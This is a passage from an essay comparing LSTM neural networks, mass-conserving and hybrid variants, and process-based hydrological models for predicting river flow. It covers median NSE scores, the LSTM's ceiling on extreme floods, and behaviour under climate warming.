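River flow is a good test of built-in physics, because hydrologists have run black-box, constrained and process-based models on the same rivers with the same weather data. The models use the weather of the preceding months to predict how much water leaves a basin, the area that drains to one point on a river. Hydrologists divide the flow by the basin's area and express it in millimetres a day, like rain. In the main comparison, black-box models predicted flow better than process-based models on rivers with no flow records. The opposite would be expected if Karpatne and colleagues are right that black-box models generalise poorly and equations carry over to new places.

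### One network for hundreds of rivers

A river depends on old weather as well as new, since rain can stay in the soil for weeks and snow may not melt until spring. The usual black-box model is therefore a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a set of stored numbers, the cells, from day to day. Each cell $c$ and its output $h$ follow

$$c_t=f_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\tanh(c_t).$$

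The new information $g_t$ lies between −1 and 1 and comes from the day's weather and the previous day's outputs. The gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old value to keep, $i_t$ sets how much new information to add, and $o_t$ sets how much to pass on. All three gates lie between 0 and 1. The predicted flow is a constant plus a weighted sum of the outputs.

Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Learning Universal, Regional, and Local Hydrological Behaviors via Machine-Learning*, trained a single LSTM on data from 531 US basins for 1999–2008 and tested it on 1989–1999. Its inputs were five daily weather variables and 27 fixed attributes of each basin, such as elevation, soil type and average rainfall. Other groups had already calibrated the process-based models used for comparison on the same weather data and years, so the team could not have made those models perform worse by calibrating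 them badly.

The score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), which compares the squared errors of the predicted flow $\hat Q$ with those of always predicting the average flow $\bar Q$:

$$\text{NSE}=1-\frac{\sum_t(\hat Q_t-Q_t)^2}{\sum_t(Q_t-\bar Q)^2}.$$

A perfect model scores 1, and the constant average scores 0. The table gives the median over the 447 basins that every model covered.

| Model | Fitted to | Median NSE |
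|---|---|---|
| LSTM, average of eight networks | all basins together | 0.758 |
| LSTM, single network | all basins together | 0.731 |
| HBV, average of 100 calibrated versions | each basin separately | 0.676 |
| mHM | each basin separately | 0.666 |
| SAC-SMA | each basin separately | 0.603 |
| mHM | all basins together | 0.527 |
| VIC | all basins together | 0.307 |

The lead is smaller for floods. The averaged LSTM underestimated the highest 2% of flows by about 16% in the median basin, compared with about 19% for HBV.

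Process-based models get worse when they have to share one set of rules across many basins, as the two results for mHM show, but the LSTM gets better. Kratzert and colleagues say it is often difficult to train an LSTM reliably on a single basin, even with decades of records. With hundreds of basins, the network can use what it learns from rivers that have had many floods to predict similar rivers that have had few. It uses the attributes to identify similar rivers, and without them the median NSE of a single network fell from 0.73 to 0.59.

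The network could also have used the attributes to identify each basin and reproduce its usual flow pattern, much as the forest model identified locations from climate and terrain. Adding random errors to the attributes made the predictions gradually worse, which is some evidence against this. A better test is to predict flow in basins that supplied no training data. Kratzert, Klotz and colleagues did this for all 531 basins in *Toward Improved Predictions in Ungauged Basins*, holding out groups of basins in turn. They report a median NSE of 0.69 for the LSTM, compared with 0.58 for the US National Water Model and 0.64 for SAC-SMA, even though SAC-SMA was calibrated on those same basins' flow records. Some held-out basins probably had close neighbours in the training set, so predictions for a region without any gauges could be worse.

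### Rare floods and a ceiling on predicted flow

Frame and colleagues (2022) kept the largest floods out of the training data and then tested models on them. *Unveiling the limits of deep learning models in hydrological extrapolation tasks* (Baste, Klotz and colleagues, 2025) reports that in this test the LSTM predicted the most extreme events better than one process-based model and only slightly worse than another, even though these floods were rarer than any it had trained on.

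Baste and colleagues found a limit that such a test can miss. Every output $h$ in an LSTM lies between −1 and 1, so with output weights $w_i$ and a constant $b$, the predicted flow must satisfy

$$\hat Q< b+\sum_i|w_i|.$$

Once training has fixed the weights, the network cannot predict a flow above this ceiling, however much rain falls. The ceiling averaged 73 mm a day for networks with 64 cells trained on 196 Swiss catchments. The training data contained a flood of 183 mm a day and 66 days above the ceiling, so the networks could not reproduce even floods they had trained on.

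The team tested the networks near the ceiling by replacing the recorded rain on 201 days of heavy rain in 25 catchments with amounts expected once in 50, 100 or 300 years. In the three catchments with the strongest response, the one-day rainfall rose by 39% from the 50-year to the 300-year event, but the LSTM's predicted flow rose by only 6%. The ratio of predicted flow to rain therefore fell by about a quarter. Hydrologists generally expect this ratio to stay the same or rise, because saturated ground cannot absorb more water. The networks never predicted more than 60 mm of flow a day, even when given 1,000 mm of rain a day for several days.

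Two parts of the network cause this, the hyperbolic tangent and the gates. The hyperbolic tangent levels off, so when a cell's value doubles from 2 to 4, its output grows by less than 4%. The gates matter more in short storms. Both $i_t$ and $g_t$ are below 1, so one day of rain adds less than 1 to a cell, however hard it rains. Baste and colleagues found that in most one-day storms, the gates either kept new information out of the cells or discarded much of what the cells already held. The networks came closer to a realistic response when the rain lasted three or five days.

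More cells and more varied data raised the limit but did not remove it. A network with 256 cells, trained on Swiss and US basins together, had a ceiling of 194 mm a day, but its highest prediction was 110, while its training data went up to 299. Penalising the largest error more heavily raised the ceiling of the smaller networks to 110 mm a day, but their prediction for the most extreme storm rose only from 60 to 63.

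The network can do well on withheld floods despite the ceiling because a flood is rare relative to its own river, while the ceiling is the same number of millimetres for every river. In a gentle, dry basin, a flood of 20 mm a day might be the worst in a century and still be far below the ceiling, and the network may have learned about such flows from wetter basins. Very few days come near the ceiling, and only about one in 10,000 exceeded it in the Swiss training data, so the failure barely affects a score over many floods.

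The Swiss study's hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of HBV's equations, had no such ceiling. Its predicted flow rose by 51% in the three catchments where the standalone LSTM's rose by 6%. HBV's equations release water roughly in proportion to what is stored, so more rain always produces more flow. But nobody has measured how these catchments would respond to a 300-year storm. The hybrid's highest prediction, 144 mm a day, was also below the largest observed flood. With the rain that actually fell on the 201 days, the standalone LSTM was more accurate, with a typical error of 1.08 mm a day against the hybrid's 1.22.

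In *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model*, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues repeated the test on withheld US floods with a hybrid model, which predicted the most extreme events slightly better than the LSTM did. Baste and colleagues point out that the LSTM's predictions for those events also lacked the few very high values that the other models produced, as a ceiling would cause. For an engineer designing a dam for a flood that has never happened, the hybrid's behaviour in extreme events is probably worth a small loss of everyday accuracy.

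### Networks that conserve water

An ordinary LSTM has no rule that water leaving a basin must have entered it. Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, built a version in which the cells hold amounts of water. Its gates work like the conservation layers described earlier, because they only divide water up and never create it. If $x_t$ is the day's precipitation, the water in the cells is

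$$m_t=R_t\,c_{t-1}+i_t\,x_t,$$

where the entries of $i_t$ add up to 1, as does each column of the matrix $R_t$, which moves water between cells. An output gate then releases a fraction $o_t$ of each cell's water and keeps the rest for the next day. One cell is a "trash cell", whose released water disappears from the basin instead of reaching the river. It stands for evaporation and other losses.

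Suppose three cells hold 30, 6 and 0 mm of water, the third is the trash cell, and no water moves between them. If 10 mm of rain falls and the input gate divides it 60:30:10, the cells then hold 36, 9 and 1 mm. If the output gate then releases 5%, 50% and 100% of these amounts, the river receives $1.8+4.5=6.3$ mm, the trash cell removes 1 mm and 38.7 mm stays in the cells. These add up to 46 mm, which equals the initial 36 mm plus the 10 mm of rain.

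The rule limits the network to the water in the rain record, which may be wrong. If gauges record 800 mm a year and the river carries 850, because the gauges missed snow or a glacier is melting, the network cannot match the river's flow for long. If the gauges record too much rain, the network can remove the surplus through the trash cell. An ordinary LSTM can learn to correct both kinds of error.

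This freedom seems to be useful. The best LSTM result that *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation* (2025) cites for the 531 US basins is a median NSE of 0.821. It came from ten networks that each received three weather datasets at once. They did better than networks with only one dataset, presumably because they could learn which dataset was most reliable in each place.

Frame and colleagues (2023) asked whether LSTMs outperform process-based models because they are not required to conserve water. Xia (2026) concludes in *From hydrological laws to catchment models* that this explains only a small part of the gap, and reports that the median NSE of a mass-conserving LSTM is within 0.02 of the ordinary LSTM's. The mass-conserving LSTM obeys the same water balance as process-based models and still outperforms them, so most of the process-based models' disadvantage must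 come from other parts of their equations.

The evidence on floods is mixed. *Fast-Slow Streamflow Model Using Mass-Conserving LSTM* (2021) cites Hoedt and colleagues as finding that the mass-conserving network works very well for extreme flows. But in Frame and colleagues' test on withheld floods, the conservation rule made predictions worse. The network's predicted flow has no fixed ceiling, because it is a sum of water amounts rather than of outputs limited to 1, but the network can still assign the wrong share of a storm's water to the river.

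A network without a built-in rule that water is conserved may still come close to conserving it. *Toward Routing River Water in Land Surface Models with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) describes an LSTM that moves runoff downstream through a river network. Over nine years, its outflow matched the runoff entering each basin about as closely as the observed outflow and that of a physics-based model did. This task is easier than predicting flow from rain because runoff already excludes the water lost to evaporation.

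### Rivers in a warmer climate

Nobody can check a river forecast for a climate 4 °C warmer, but some forecasts are more plausible than others. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections* (2024), Wi and Steinschneider built on an experiment they had published in 2022. In both studies, they raised recorded temperatures by up to 4 °C and left precipitation unchanged. More water should then evaporate, so less should reach the river, except where glaciers are melting.

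In the 2022 experiment, an LSTM trained on 15 Californian basins wrongly predicted more flow in six of them, while all three process-based models predicted less flow everywhere. A network trained on 531 US basins made the same mistake in only 27, some of them fed by glaciers. Giving the Californian network a process-based model's estimate of evaporation as an extra input helped only when that model's physics was good. SAC-SMA's estimate eliminated all six errors, but estimates from either of the other two models increased the number of errors.

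The 2024 experiment tested whether the size of the loss was plausible, using 212 basins around the Great Lakes. Most of the models take potential evaporation as an input, the amount that would evaporate if the ground never dried out. Hamon's formula calculates it from temperature and day length, while Priestley and Taylor's also uses the energy available from sunlight and other radiation. The two formulas give similar values in today's climate, but after 4 °C of warming Hamon's are about 16% higher. Earlier research had found that temperature-based formulas exaggerate the effect of warming, because hot weather in the past usually came with strong sunshine, which will not increase in proportion to temperature.

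The three process-based models predicted a median loss of flow of 17–25% with the temperature formula, but only 6–9% with the energy formula. The LSTM predicted a 20% loss even with the energy formula. It had apparently learned to estimate evaporation from temperature, which was a reliable guide in the training data, and did not use the better information. The same kind of confounding caused the climate emulators' errors about carbon dioxide. The LSTM trained across the whole country had the same problem, with a median predicted loss of about 25% in the Great Lakes basins. Its training data included much warmer places, but these also tend to be sunnier, so adding more basins would not necessarily separate the effects of temperature and sunlight.

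Conserving water did not solve the problem. The mass-conserving LSTM gave similar losses with either formula because it can send any amount of water to the trash cell. Wi and Steinschneider added a rule that returns water to the river if the trash cell removes more than the potential evaporation. With this rule, the model's losses closely followed those of the process-based models for both formulas.

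The extra rule reduced accuracy only slightly. In unseen basins and later years, the network's median NSE was 0.66, compared with 0.68 for the ordinary LSTM and 0.47–0.50 for process-based models with parameters borrowed from nearby basins. Its water losses also agreed well with a satellite-based estimate of evaporation, whereas the trash cell without the rule sometimes removed two to five times as much. This check is not fully independent, because the satellite-based estimate also uses the Priestley–Taylor formula.

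The process-based models are an imperfect standard because, with the temperature formula, they also predicted losses that Wi and Steinschneider consider unrealistic. Their equations passed on an error in the input. The new rule also passes on input errors, and it would be wrong in a basin that loses water underground or through canals. Nor did it protect the network from other errors. When the researchers updated fixed attributes such as average temperature to match the warmer climate, all three Great Lakes networks, including the two that conserve water, predicted more flow at 15–40% of the sites. The national LSTM remained stable after the same change, so on this point varied data helped more than the constraints did.

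### Hybrids, damaged equations and better ones

Hybrid models have a mixed record in ordinary years. In the Swiss study, the hybrid's median NSE was 0.79, compared with 0.84 for the LSTM and 0.64 for HBV alone. In four catchments, the hybrid predicted the timing of the flow correctly, but its predicted amounts drifted further from the measurements over the years. Baste and colleagues attribute this drift to water-balance errors that the hybrid could not correct because it has to conserve water.

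It is also unclear how much of a hybrid's accuracy comes from its physics. The Swiss hybrid runs 16 copies of HBV and averages their outputs, and its LSTM sets 210 parameters every day. Xia cites a 2026 result in which 16 copies with fixed parameters scored 0.71 and a single copy scored 0.63, so much of the benefit may come from averaging many flexible models. Xia also cites Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2024), who deliberately damaged the equations inside such hybrids and found that the networks fitted the data almost as well. The "soil water" in such a hybrid may therefore be as misleading as the heat-loss coefficient in the earlier lake example.

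Xia's own model, CaRT⁺, is evidence that a model built from equations doesn't have to give up accuracy, although earlier comparisons suggested that it did. CaRT⁺ follows three principles: water is conserved, it flows from higher to lower potential, and averaging over varied land leaves a memory of past weather. Xia started from a simple model with 11 parameters per basin, and used AI agents to help find where it failed and to test corrections based on hypotheses from the hydrological literature. The final model has 35 parameters per basin and no neural network in its daily calculations. The table shows median NSE in years held out from training, with one trained model of each kind.

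| Basins | CaRT⁺ | LSTM | LSTM variant with separate basin attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 602 in Britain | 0.863 | 0.869 | 0.862 |
| 593 in the United States | 0.765 | 0.751 | 0.754 |
| 505 in Australia | 0.778 | 0.762 | 0.753 |

Averages of three LSTMs still slightly outperformed averaged CaRT⁺ models in Britain and the United States, by 0.003–0.012. The Australian result is the most convincing because the Australian basins are drier than the others and Xia did not use them to develop the model.

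If other groups can reproduce this, the LSTM's lead came from weaknesses in particular equations, not a limit on what equations can do. The LSTM still contributed to the discovery, because its scores showed that the weather data contained information existing process-based models were not using. Data also shaped the new equations, since Xia kept a correction only if it improved predictions for at least some kinds of basin without making them worse overall. That process could favour a correction that fits the past for the wrong reason, and a high score in recent years cannot show whether the model would lose the right amount of water in a warmer climate.
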